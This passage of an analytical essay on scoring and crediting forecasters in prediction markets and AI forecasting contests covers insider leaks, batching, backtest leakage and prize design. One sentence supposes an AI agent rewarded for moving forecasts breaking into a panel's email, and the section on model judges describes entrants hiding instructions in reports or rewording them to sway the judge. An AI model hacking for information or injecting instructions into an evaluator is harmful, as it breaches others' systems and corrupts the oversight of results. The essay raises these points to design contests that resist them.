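| Time-averaged score against 50% | 21.4 | 21.4 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Time-averaged score against the market price | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |

Leave-one-out and Shapley credit require a deadline. Here, the deadline falls after publication in the race case and before publication in the leak case. The last row assumes that forecasts stay sealed and that the market price jumps to 95% when the panel publishes.

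Under the market scoring rule, the fastest forecaster earns 100 × ln(0.95/0.5) = 64.2 points and the next one earns nothing, even if everyone would have known about the vote a minute later. The insider earns the same 64.2 points for being a day ahead. The score depends on how far a forecaster moved the forecast, not on how soon somebody else would have moved it.

The fastest forecaster would lose 230.3 points on a refusal, but the expected gain is still 49.5 points, so operators have good reason to spend money on being first. Some already do. The essay *many prediction markets would be better off as batched* describes how Polymarket's price jumped the moment Joe Biden posted that he was leaving the 2024 presidential race. At least one person, and probably many, had built a system to watch his posts and buy immediately. The public gained almost nothing from this, because Biden had just announced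 the news himself.

Shapley credit splits the 64.2 points among everyone who reads the news before the deadline, so reading it a second earlier earns nothing extra. The organiser still awards all 64.2 points for news of a vote that it could have read on the panel's website. Leave-one-out gives each forecaster in the race no credit, because the nine others could replace that forecaster.

A one-second lead also adds almost nothing to a time-averaged score, but frequent monitoring does raise it. Each day of delay after the vote lowers the score by 2.1 points. A system that checks the news once a week would learn of the vote three and a half days late on average and lose 7.5 points. One that checks every hour would lose less than 0.05 points, so a faster connection would help it very little.

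None of the five schemes can distinguish the insider from someone who worked out how the panel would vote. All of them give the insider at least as much credit as the other forecasters.

### Should a leak earn credit?

The argument for crediting a forecaster who uses a leak is that the leak is real information. Anyone who reads the forecast during the day before publication sees 95% instead of 50%, and doctors or investors can act on it. Prediction markets exist to gather facts that only a few people know, and it is hard for them to do that while banning everyone who knows something. Forecaster 3, who has earned credit throughout the drug example for knowing about the factory inspection, might well work at the factory.

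The argument against this payment is that it rewards access instead of judgement. The insider's score on this question is no guide to how well they will forecast the next one, so an organiser who weights forecasters by past scores will trust the insider too much. Payment also gives people a reason to steal information or break a duty of confidence. An AI agent with internet access and a reward for moving the forecast would earn as much by breaking into the panel's email as by studying the trial. An early price move can also do harm by itself, for example by warning the target of a military raid.

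The best-known case concerns the capture of Nicolás Maduro by US forces in Venezuela in January 2026. On 23 April prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, with using classified information about the operation to make about $409,881 from thirteen trades on Polymarket. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls this the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, reports that the stake was $33,000.

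If the charges are right, the shares cost between seven and eight cents for each dollar they paid out. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule with *b* = 100, moving a forecast from 7.5% to 95% earns 254 points, about four times as much as moving it from 50% to 95%. Leaks earn the most points when they concern events that hardly anyone expects, such as secret operations.

Other cases involve civilians. In September 2026 a KPMG employee reportedly faced charges over Polymarket bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). The following month Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary*). Long-shot bets can win by luck, so the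 scrutiny does not establish that anyone cheated.

US regulators have some authority here, but its limits are unsettled. Contracts on exchanges that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates fall under the Commodity Exchange Act and the commission's rules, as Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*. In October the Securities and Exchange Commission was also monitoring the markets for insider trading and fraud, according to Stephanie's (2026) *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*. Contracts on company earnings have raised new questions about which federal rules apply.

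Van Dyke was still awaiting trial in New York in early December. Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reports that the court has put off until trial the question of whether the contracts are swaps, a type of derivative that the Commodity Exchange Act covers.

The platforms say they can catch insiders themselves. Polymarket has referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insider dealing (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Transparency is more limited on Polymarket, where everyone can see a suspicious trade but pseudonyms hide who made it. *ForesightFlow* (2026) points out that open access, visible trades and pseudonymous accounts make these markets good at gathering information but also easy places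 to trade on secrets.

Proving a leak from prices alone is difficult. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) tried to measure informed trading in 18 markets about the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran. The method requires the time of the event, among other data, and only one of the 18 markets met all four of its requirements. A contest organiser would face the same problem, because they can't tell whether a forecast moved suspiciously early without knowing when the news came out.

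Insiders might also drive away honest participants, who lose money to them. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, looked for this effect in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Informed trades moved prices more in single-name markets, where the outcome depends on one company or person, than in broad ones. Yet trading costs were only modestly higher in single-name markets, and market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, earned twice as much per contract there. Bartlett attributes this to ordinary traders, who tend to bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly resolve No and so, in effect, cover the market makers' losses to insiders.

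A contest that runs on a market scoring rule has no such protection, since the organiser pays the insider directly. An organiser who needs the earliest possible public forecast gets something for the 64.2 points, though only legally obtained information is safe to buy. An organiser who wants to know which AI system forecasts best gets nothing useful. For both, it is sensible to base credit on how the forecaster obtained the information rather than how few people had it, so a system that finds an obscure public filing deserves its credit.

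### Batching reports

Financial exchanges have the same problem with speed. They process orders one at a time, so the first trader to react to public news can profit at the expense of traders who are a fraction of a second slower. Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), call this a flaw in market design. They propose collecting all orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and matching them in a single auction at one price.

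A market scoring rule can work in batches even though it has no buyers and sellers to match. The organiser could collect sealed reports for a minute and then process them in random order. Anyone who reports only once still does best by reporting honestly.

In the race, whichever of the ten is drawn first gets 64.2 points, so each averages 6.4. Batching therefore reproduces the Shapley split without computing it, and it shares Shapley's weakness to extra accounts.

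Batching removes most of the value of a small speed advantage. Suppose one system reacts to news in one second, another reacts in two, and each batch lasts one minute. The slower system misses a batch that the faster one catches only if the news arrives between one and two seconds before the close, which happens one time in 60. On average, the faster system earns 32.6 points and the slower one 31.6. Without batching, they would earn 64.2 and zero.

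The right interval between auctions depends on the question. In *The Case For Alternative Ordering Mechanisms in Prediction Markets*, the blogger humaninvariant suggests ten seconds for live sport, a minute for news events such as the end of a government shutdown, and an hour for elections at least three years away. Auctions could also follow the course of the event, for example at each change of ends in a tennis match. The blogger thinks existing platforms are very unlikely to adopt any of this because they have no incentive to. A contest organiser does not have the platforms' conflict of interest.

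Batching prevents forecasters in the same batch from building on each other's reports. If forecaster 1 (trial report) and forecaster 3 (factory inspection) both report 70% within the same minute, the posted forecast stays at 70%, and the move to 90% has to wait for the next batch. A one-minute delay is a minor drawback. But batching does nothing about an insider who is a day ahead, unless the interval is longer than a day.

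### Shrinking the subsidy

Another remedy is to pay less for information that is about to become public. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (Dudík, Frongillo and Vaughan, 2014) starts with the problem of "just-in-time arbitrage", in which traders close to the source of the information make guaranteed profits just before the organiser can adjust the price.

The simplest version reduces *b*, the number that sets the size of the payments, and scales the recorded number of shares by the same factor so that the posted forecast doesn't change. With *b* = 100 and 84.7 Yes shares outstanding, the price is 70%. With *b* = 10 and 8.47 shares, it is still 70%, but every later change earns a tenth as much. If the organiser makes this switch just before the panel's vote, the move from 50% to 95% earns 6.4 points.

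Unfortunately, the smaller *b* also cuts the reward for everything else, including news about the factory, to a tenth. It reduces the penalty for distorting the posted forecast too, so a forecaster who dragged it from 95% back to 50% would lose an expected 4.9 points instead of 49.5.

Dudík and colleagues' main design avoids the first problem by cutting the payment only for the information that is about to come out. In the drug example, the organiser would run one market on all four combinations of a favourable or unfavourable vote and approval or refusal. Just before the vote, the organiser replaces the cost function with one that has three properties:

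1. A trader who knows only the result of the vote can move the price to match it but earns nothing.
2. The forecast of approval given each possible vote stays the same, so nothing that traders have already contributed disappears.
3. A trader who knows something more earns as much as before. Moving the forecast from 95% to 98% because of good factory news would still pay 3.1 points after an approval.

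The organiser doesn't need to know how the panel voted, and its maximum loss doesn't rise. The design works for many kinds of question, but it fails, for example, in a market that prices two events separately when the announcement reveals only how many of them happened.

The organiser can also reduce the payment gradually. Dudík and colleagues give the example of a market on whether US unemployment will fall below 5.8% by the end of the year. As the year runs out, the government has less time to act on the forecast, so the forecast becomes less useful and the payment should shrink.

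Both versions assume that the organiser knows when the information will come out. This holds for panel votes, economic statistics and sports results, but not for a president's decision to withdraw or a leak. By the time the organiser reacts to a surprise and reduces *b*, the fastest system has already taken the 64.2 points. Dudík and colleagues mention an alternative by Brahma and others that adapts when it detects an increase in available information, but it has no guaranteed limit on the organiser's loss.

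### Giving the public news its own place

The organiser could also treat the news itself as a participant. In the Shapley game for the race, the panel's vote would be an eleventh player with the same information as the ten forecasters. Each player would get 5.8 points, so the forecasters would still collect 58.4 of the 64.2 points. This barely reduces their credit, because the Shapley method gives the news the same share as each forecaster who read it.

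Putting the news in the baseline works much better, so that every group starts with it. All ten forecasters then get zero for repeating the vote. A forecaster who draws more from the news than the baseline does still earns credit for the difference. If the organiser's own system reads the vote and reaches only 80%, a forecaster who correctly says 95% adds 17.2 points.

Under a market scoring rule, the organiser's system would have to report each announcement before any forecaster did, and specialised rivals will usually be faster. Batching removes the need to be first. If the system takes 20 seconds to read an announcement and each batch lasts a minute, the organiser can process its own report before the others in the batch. For most announcements, forecasters then earn credit only for what they add to that report.

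An insider's knowledge isn't in any public source, so this baseline doesn't reduce the insider's credit. None of the three remedies deals with unexpected leaks, which require rules about how forecasters may obtain information and a way to enforce them.

### Auditing a test on past events

Outcome leakage can occur in backtests, where researchers give an AI system only the information available at some past date and ask about events that have happened since. Unlike a news leak, it doesn't involve anyone getting information before its release. Backtests give a score in hours instead of months, but the score is valid only if the system can't see what happened next.

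A leaked answer looks just like added information. Suppose a program copies the market price on every question except one in fifty, where its search results show the outcome. On those questions, the squared gap between the program's forecast and the price equals the price's own Brier score. The best blend of the two therefore gives the program a weight of one and the market a weight of zero. A test designed to catch copiers would indicate that the price adds nothing to the program's forecast.

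In *AIA Forecaster*, Bridgewater's researchers audited their own system for leaks of later information. They told a search service to return nothing later than 21 July 2024, but it still gave them a company's share price from July 2025, taken from a live widget on an older page. When they asked about a chess player's ranking, the service used the current Wikipedia article, which covered a tournament in January 2025.

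The researchers had a language model check 4,411 search results for signs of later knowledge, and it flagged 236. They then checked 502 results by hand. Only 16 of the 81 flagged results in that sample were real leaks, and the model had missed nine other leaks in the sample. The researchers estimated from these figures that about 1.65% of all search results leaked.

They then tested how much the leaks could have helped.

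| Treatment of suspected leaks | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.1159 |
| Remove every flagged response | 0.1161 |
| Replace the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags | 0.1166 |

The largest change is 0.0007, about a fifth of the full system's 0.0034 lead over the superforecasters on the same benchmark. Leaks of this size would therefore not have reversed the result.

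The 1.65% estimate is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of all results, so the sample appears to have included extra flagged ones. Nine of the 421 unflagged results in the sample were leaks. At that rate, the 4,175 unflagged results in the full set would contain about 89 leaks, compared with the researchers' estimate of 26, and the overall rate would be about 3.1%. Both tests in the table also rely on the flags, so they can't measure the effect of leaks that the checking model missed.

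The strongest support for the system is therefore its result on the 64 questions that were still open when it forecast them.

The same team found much worse leakage when they swapped in other language models. OpenAI's OSS-120b seemed to be the best of them on the heavily traded markets, with a Brier score of 0.1076, which would also have beaten the market price's 0.111. But 17.09% of its news queries returned leaked information about the event, affecting 57% of the questions. The researchers called its apparent lead a "mirage". The other models used the same search pipeline without benefiting as much, so auditing one model for leakage is a poor guide to how much another benefits from it.

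### Questions that give away their answers

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers, even with a perfect search filter. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 backtest can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

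Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early, so they needed no forecasting. In another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can also give away the answer in their details. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that unless it had happened. Simple classifiers got more than 80% of that dataset's yes/no questions right by exploiting such shortcuts.

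Search engines can also leak later information through their rankings. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute came up prominently. The pages may have been old, but their ranking reflected later interest in Wuhan. Filtering out pages that mention later events can't fix this. A search system built before the forecast date would, but it might find less.

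Stated training cutoffs are unreliable too. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that this isn't proof of later training data, since newspapers had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, since the training data can't be newer than that.

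Backtests are even riskier as a training reward. A model that trains on a question about who won an election also learns something about who won the earlier primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents that, but it trains the model only to predict the near future. Paleka and colleagues know of no complete solution, and acknowledge they haven't shown that these flaws inflated any published result.

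### How much models remember

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven measured the effect of memory by comparing 15 models' accuracy on events before and after each model's training cutoff. All eleven models with enough pre-cutoff events to compare were more accurate on those events, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

On the initial 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models that run on a local computer had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the average of ten large commercial models. On 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, the gap was 8.9%. Most of the large models had later training cutoffs than the small ones, so more of the initial questions' outcomes were in their training data. On the later questions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

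Some of that reshuffling is noise, because 94 questions are too few to rank 15 models reliably. The evidence that the gap narrowed is stronger. To rule out a difference in the type of question, Douven used only the 48 later questions from the original set, and the gap was still just 13.4%.

A common check for memorised answers is to look for unusually confident forecasts on older events. Two Gemini models made such forecasts, but the Claude models did not, even though they were also more accurate on older events. A model can have memorised an outcome and still give a cautious probability, so a test based on confidence would not have flagged the Claude models.

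Li and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their test on Polymarket questions, the four Claude models scored slightly worse (by 0.010 to 0.031) on events from before the end of 2024 than on events from after June 2025, though memory should have helped them on the earlier events. One explanation is that Polymarket lists huge numbers of minor questions that few people write about, while Douven chose questions with at least 75 traders. Li and colleagues did find signs of memory among prominent events, which the models predicted better than obscure ones before the cutoff and worse after it.

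In their later period, part of some models' advantage over a constant forecast could also have come from memory. Three of the four Claude models had stated cutoffs after June 2025, the latest in January 2026. The fourth, Opus 4.1, had a cutoff of March 2025 and the largest advantage of the four.

The two papers also disagree about the cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Douven dates to August 2025 and Li and colleagues date to January 2026. If the later date is right, some of the questions Douven counted as clean were not clean for that model. An organiser who relies on published cutoffs faces the same uncertainty.

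*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tests more directly whether models that read central-bank statements to forecast the economy are recalling outcomes from their training. A model trained on commentary from 2022 can remember that inflation rose instead of inferring it from a 2021 statement. One probe gives the model only a date and asks about an outcome it could know only from later text. Another compares successive versions from a single model family to see whether each does better on outcomes that its training could have included. Economic data series are too short for the obvious test, which is to compare forecast accuracy with and without the suspect model.

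### Why the question must still be open

These audits search only for known routes by which an answer could reach the model, so they can find leaks but can't show that none remain. No such search is needed if the question is still undecided when the system forecasts it. The outcome doesn't exist yet, so it can't be in the training data, on a web page, in a search ranking or in the choice of question. Paleka and colleagues call forecasting unresolved questions and waiting for the answers the gold standard, though it can take months or years.

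Saving search results while a question is still open, as Tao's team did in ForecastGym, keeps later news out of the test, and researchers can rerun a system on the saved pages as often as they like. But a newer model's training data may include the answers, so the archive is only safe for models whose training ended before the pages were saved.

A question can count as open only while the event is undecided, even if the organiser hasn't closed it yet. A match may have finished an hour before anyone records the score, and a system that looks up the result is not forecasting. The organiser also has to choose the questions in advance and score all of them, because the ones that resolve early tend to resolve yes.

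Using only open questions doesn't prevent forecasts from relying on leaked news. The panel's vote existed for a day before publication, and the insider could have used it while the question was still open. A system that beats the market price on a live question either used information or judgement that the price lacked or was lucky, and its score can't show whether it obtained any such information honestly.

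## Setting up a contest that pays for added information

An organiser who wants to pay for what each forecaster adds can run the contest in eight steps:

1. Say what the credit is for.
2. Choose the questions and promise to score all of them.
3. Freeze the baseline, which is the best public forecast at the deadline.
4. Collect sealed forecasts, each with its reasons.
5. Publish them and open a second round.
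6. Compute the credit when the questions resolve.
7. Audit the entrants who stand to win.
8. Report each credit with an interval, next to the score of a program that copied the baseline.

### Say what the credit is for

| Purpose | Scheme | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking forecasters | Average improvement of sealed forecasts on the frozen baseline | Two entrants with the same clue both get full credit |
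| Paying for information | Shapley credit for pieces of evidence, with a fixed model turning evidence into probabilities | Credit depends on how well that model reads the evidence |
| Keeping a public forecast current | Market scoring rule with reports in batches | Pays for leaks |
| Setting weights in a combined forecast | Weights learned from past questions, after correcting habitual errors | Unreliable when track records are short |
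| Training a model | Log or Brier score, with the baseline in the prompt | Single outcomes are a noisy signal |

A contest can serve two of these purposes if it keeps two scores. For example, it could rank entrants on their sealed forecasts and separately learn weights for the public forecast.

Weak forecasters can be useful when their forecasts are combined using learned weights. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a weighted average of two weaker language models' forecasts matched or beat the strongest single model in 11 of 16 comparisons on ForecastBench. Adding more models did not consistently help, so an organiser who wants the best combined forecast may need only a few entrants.

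### Choose the questions and freeze the baseline

Correcting a price improves the expected Brier score by the square of the price's error. If the price is 97% and the true chance is 99%, the best possible forecast improves the score by 0.0004 on average. If the price is 50% and the true chance is 60%, the improvement is 0.01, or 25 times as much. According to Dominus, about half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves forecasters little room to add information. A contest for added information should favour questions with prices well away from 0% and 100%.

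Every entrant should answer the same questions, because an entrant who could choose them could look better without forecasting better. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market where its price was closest to 50%. The difference between the most and least certain groups of questions was 0.035 in Brier score, twice the margin by which the superforecasters beat the market price.

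The organiser should record the baseline when the forecasts are due. On 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions, the ten-day-old price that the models saw had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price on the due date scored 0.0767. Anyone measured against the old price could gain 0.0076 by looking up the new price and submitting it. That is more than Bridgewater's system added to the market price on heavily traded questions.

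### Take forecasts in two rounds

In the sealed round, entrants submit a probability and their reasons before a common deadline. Sealing the entries has the same effect as hiding the crowd's forecast. Only credit from this round counts toward the ranking.

The second round lets entrants combine clues. In the drug example, all three forecasters say 70% in the sealed round, and each can move to 90% after reading the others' reasons. Paying each of them for beating the first-round median would award 25.1 points three times for the same combination, which the organiser could have made itself. It is cheaper to use the second round to produce a better public forecast and, if changes are paid for at all, to use a market scoring rule.

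Two rounds also give entrants a reason to withhold information. Forecaster 3 could leave the factory inspection out of the first-round reasons and be the only one to reach 90% in the second. Sempere suggested splitting the entrants into two teams to encourage sharing. Each member's reward rises with their own score and their teammates' average score, and falls as the other team's score rises, so members gain by telling their teammates everything. Sempere thought this too wasteful, because both teams do the same research. It also gives each team a reason to keep its findings from everyone else. The organiser can instead pay entrants for how much their reasons help someone else forecast, which requires a reader who can also forecast afresh without having seen those reasons.

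### Rerun the same model with information withheld

Sempere also proposed a fuller version of the two-forecast scheme, which shows a newcomer other people's forecasts one at a time and asks for a new forecast after each. Computing a full Shapley value would also require knowing what the newcomer would have forecast after seeing, say, only the third one. Sempere pointed out that this can't be done with people, because they can't be made to forget the forecasts they have already seen. But a bot starts each run from the same state and sees only what the organiser gives it.

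Suppose a bot has found the factory news, so it takes the role of forecaster 3. The organiser runs it three times on the drug question, which resolves yes.

| What the bot sees | Combined forecast of what it sees | Bot's forecast | Bot's credit | Credit to the newly shown forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 50% | 70% | 33.6 | |
| Forecaster 1's forecast and reasons | 70% | 90% | 25.1 | 25.1 |
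| Forecasters 1 and 2's forecasts and reasons | 70% | 90% | 25.1 | 0 |

In each run, the bot earns credit for how much its forecast improves on the combined forecast of what it saw. A bot that only copies would forecast 50%, 70% and 70%, and earn nothing in any run. The last column shows the payment to the other forecasters for how much their reasons improved the bot's forecast.

Sempere's formula adds up the bot's credits, which gives 83.9 points, more than the 58.8 that all the information is worth. Revealing the forecasts in more stages would raise the total further. Dividing the 83.9 by the number of runs gives 28.0, which equals forecaster 3's Shapley value in this example. Forecasters 1 and 2 have the same clue, so only the one shown first gets credit. Averaging over both orders gives each 12.6.

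How much a bot earns depends on how the organiser combines the forecasts. A bot with no clue of its own could read the reasons given by forecasters 1 and 3, forecast 90% while their median stayed at 70%, and earn 25.1 points for combining their two clues. An organiser that wants to pay only for added information should have its own model read the same reasons and use that model's forecast instead of the median.

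The main expense is the number of runs, because a single run is a poor guide to a model's average forecast. In *AIA Forecaster*, scores from single forecasts varied widely even when averaged over 1,610 questions, and combining ten forecasts did much better. If a model's runs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that variation alone adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score. Averaging ten runs cuts this to 0.001. Every stage needs the same number of runs, or the difference in score between stages will partly reflect how many runs were averaged. With 300 questions, three stages and ten runs per question at each stage, each entrant needs 9,000 runs.

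The method also rests on several assumptions:

- **The model did not learn the information in training.** Nobody can withhold training data. If the model's training included the trial report, the run without the report already reflects it, and the report will look worthless. The test is safest for sources published after training ended.
- **The information is missing everywhere.** Removing one article about the inspection achieves nothing if another article in the search results reports it. The organiser has to withhold every account of the same event.
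- **Nothing else changes.** The model version, prompt and saved web pages must be identical across runs.
- **The organiser controls the runs.** An operator who runs the bot privately could show it the withheld source anyway.

Even then, the answer is the value of a source to one model. A better reader might get more from it.

ForecastBench has already run a simple version, giving its own baseline models the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs, using an index on which always saying 50% scores 50 and higher is better. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9, so the models did much better with the price but still worse than the price alone. Because each pair uses the same question, differences in difficulty cancel out.

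### Split the work between informants and judges

Conitzer proposed a two-group design in which informants describe their evidence and judges turn it into a shared forecast. For an election, an informant might be a friend of a candidate's campaign staff, and a judge might be a retired campaign manager who no longer hears gossip.

Suppose there are two judges, A and B, and the three forecasters in the drug example are the informants. The regulator approves the drug.

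| Report | Judge A moves to | Judge B moves to | Informant's pay | A's pay | B's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% | | 0 | 0 |
| Forecaster 1: trial report | 65% | 70% | 33.6 | 26.2 | 7.4 |
| Forecaster 2: trial report | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecaster 3: factory inspection | 85% | 90% | 25.1 | 19.4 | 5.7 |

Informants are paid for the improvement that follows their report, and judges earn market-scoring-rule payments for their own moves. Each group earns 58.8 points in total, so the organiser pays twice as much for the information as under a market scoring rule alone, but can scale the two groups' payments separately. Informants' pay still depends on the order of their reports, and judges who move several times can still bluff.

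A language model could replace the judges. It needs no payment and so has no reason to bluff, and the organiser can rerun it on the reports in any order, but it is unclear how accurate it would be. Recent trials separate gathering reports from judging them, though without paying for either. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 bots that used different language models but the same prompt. The twelve best all got their news from one service, AskNews, so they were in effect twelve judges reading much the same reports. Their average scores against the other bots ranged from 5.9 for the twelfth to 11.3 for GPT-5.1, with overlapping intervals. The choice of judge may matter, but 297 questions were not enough to rank them reliably.

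The informant may be the harder role to fill. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the best of these simple bots came 18th out of 173 in the main tournament. A similar bot came second out of 96 a year earlier, before rivals built more elaborate systems around their models. In Tao's ForecastGym tests, too, missed information explained much more of the models' gap to the market than misread information did.

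Using a model as the judge gives entrants new ways to cheat. If the model is public, they can privately test hundreds of wordings until one moves it. They can also hide instructions in a report. Scoring against the real outcome limits the damage. If the true chance is 70% and a report pushes the judge from 50% to 95%, its author should expect to lose 24.1 points, while the author of a report that moves the judge to 70% should expect to gain 8.2. But an entrant could still earn credit by writing "you are usually too cautious", which could correct the judge's habits without adding any news about the drug. The organiser should correct those habits first, and pick the judge at random from several models after the reports are in.

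Outcomes can take months, but letting the judge estimate each report's value immediately is risky. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a 10% chance. One fact raises the chance to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. A seller knows both facts.

| What the seller reveals | Judge's forecast | Value by the judge's own estimate | Expected credit against the real outcome |
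|---|---|---|---|
| The first fact only | 40% | 31.1 | −4.7 |
| Both facts | 20% | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The seller does best to leave out the correction if the judge's opinion sets the pay, but to include it if the outcome does. For cases without a checkable outcome, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider a remedy that lets other copies of the AI add corrections and has the evaluator value every contribution at the end. They show that this can still fail when a misleading correction is easy to produce and the evidence against it is hard to produce.

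### Divide the prize money

A fair credit score can still lead to dishonest forecasts if only the winner gets paid. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. If the first forecaster instead reports anything above 90%, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, and so expects to win 80% of the time.

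People do this in real contests. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results said he had modelled his competitors' submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its single winner by a fixed rule, without chance, can always make honesty strictly best. Their solution is a lottery. With *n* forecasters, each wins with probability

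1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average of the others' scores),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. The first forecaster in the example now has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

A lottery in which better scores improve the odds rewards honest forecasts, but greater accuracy barely raises an entrant's chance of winning. With 20 entrants, someone whose Brier score is 0.02 better than the others' average has a 5.1% chance instead of 5%. Accuracy counts for more if the organizer runs one lottery per question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, provided there are many independent questions. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that, with this method, the number of questions needed to find the best forecaster grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. In a contest won by the highest score, it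 grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters if everyone is honest. They knew of no meaningful competition that had used such a lottery.

Their own alternative keeps a fixed rule but scores each forecaster against the average forecast of the most accurate other forecasters instead of the outcome, because a single yes or no is a noisy record of the true chance. On 50 questions from a 2023 contest with 1,683 forecasters, these scores predicted accuracy on new questions better than ordinary scores did. The method suits a contest meant to find skilled forecasters, but it works against one that pays for added information. If the best peers say 70% and one forecaster, who alone knows about the factory inspection, correctly says 90%, the method counts the 20-point difference as an error, while someone who copied the peers would get a perfect score.

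Metaculus squares each entrant's summed Peer scores to set prizes, so on one leaderboard from its AI tournaments, an entrant with 4,020 points won $9,658 and another with 2,737 points won $4,477. The second entrant had 68% as many points as the first but won 46% as much money.

Squaring totals gives weak entrants more reason to gamble than strong ones. In the spring 2026 tournament, the winning bot's scores had a standard deviation of about 32 points per question, judging from its published interval. Over 297 questions, luck would move a total by about 550 points either way. That adds about 2% to the average squared total of an entrant who expects 4,000 points, but roughly doubles it for one who expects 500.

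Dividing the pool in proportion to the lottery's chances would keep forecasters honest if they care only about their average pay. But in a $10,000 contest with 20 entrants, an entrant whose score is 0.02 better than the rest would get only $510, while an average one would get $500. Vitali and Pinson tested the same kind of rule on wind forecasts, which helps explain why the highest and lowest payments to their models were nearly equal.

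An organiser with a flexible budget can make skill worth more. They could pay each entrant $500, plus $20 for every 0.001 of average improvement on the baseline's Brier score, and subtract $20 for every 0.001 of shortfall. An entrant 0.02 better than the baseline would get $900, and one 0.02 worse would get $100. Pay changes in proportion to the score unless someone falls more than 0.025 behind, so exaggerating forecasts doesn't help. The organiser would also need to limit each operator to one entry, since a second account would collect another $500.

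### Ask enough questions

When Metaculus first tried ranking people by average Peer score, the leaders had all answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. With a minimum of 30 questions, the new leaders had answered between 30 and 40. The winners would cluster just above any threshold, and anyone even one question short of it was left out of the ranking.

Metaculus now averages each forecaster's scores over at least 40 questions, counting any missing questions as zero. Someone who averages +60 over four questions gets 240/40 = 6, while someone who averages +20 over 40 questions keeps the 20. In its bot tournaments, Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores, which has a similar effect. In spring 2026, two bots had averages that would have put them in the top five, but they had answered only 51 and 137 questions and finished 41st and 21st, respectively.

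With the 32-point standard deviation per question, an average over four questions has a standard error of 32/√4 = 16 points. Among 1,000 people with no skill, the luckiest would average about +50, while the winning bot of spring 2026 averaged 18.9 over 288 questions.

To put an interval around a credit score:

1. For each question, subtract the baseline's score from the forecaster's.
2. Take the average of these differences and their standard deviation.
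3. Divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error.
4. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus about two standard errors.

In spring 2026, the interval for Metaculus' bot team against its professionals ran from −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. With the same spread, 60 questions would give an interval of about ±4.7 points, 300 would give ±2.1, and reaching ±1 would take nearly 1,300. Metaculus (2026) plans 300 to 500 questions for each of its main seasonal tournaments and about 60 for its automated two-week ones. The two-week tournaments give bot makers quick feedback but have too few questions to reveal any but large differences.

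Questions that resolve together count as one. Suppose an entrant averages +3 points over 400 questions with a standard deviation of 18. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 4.8, which looks like real skill. If the 400 questions are really 100 events, each asked about in four nearly identical ways, the interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6, which includes zero. Metaculus gives overlapping questions less weight for this reason.

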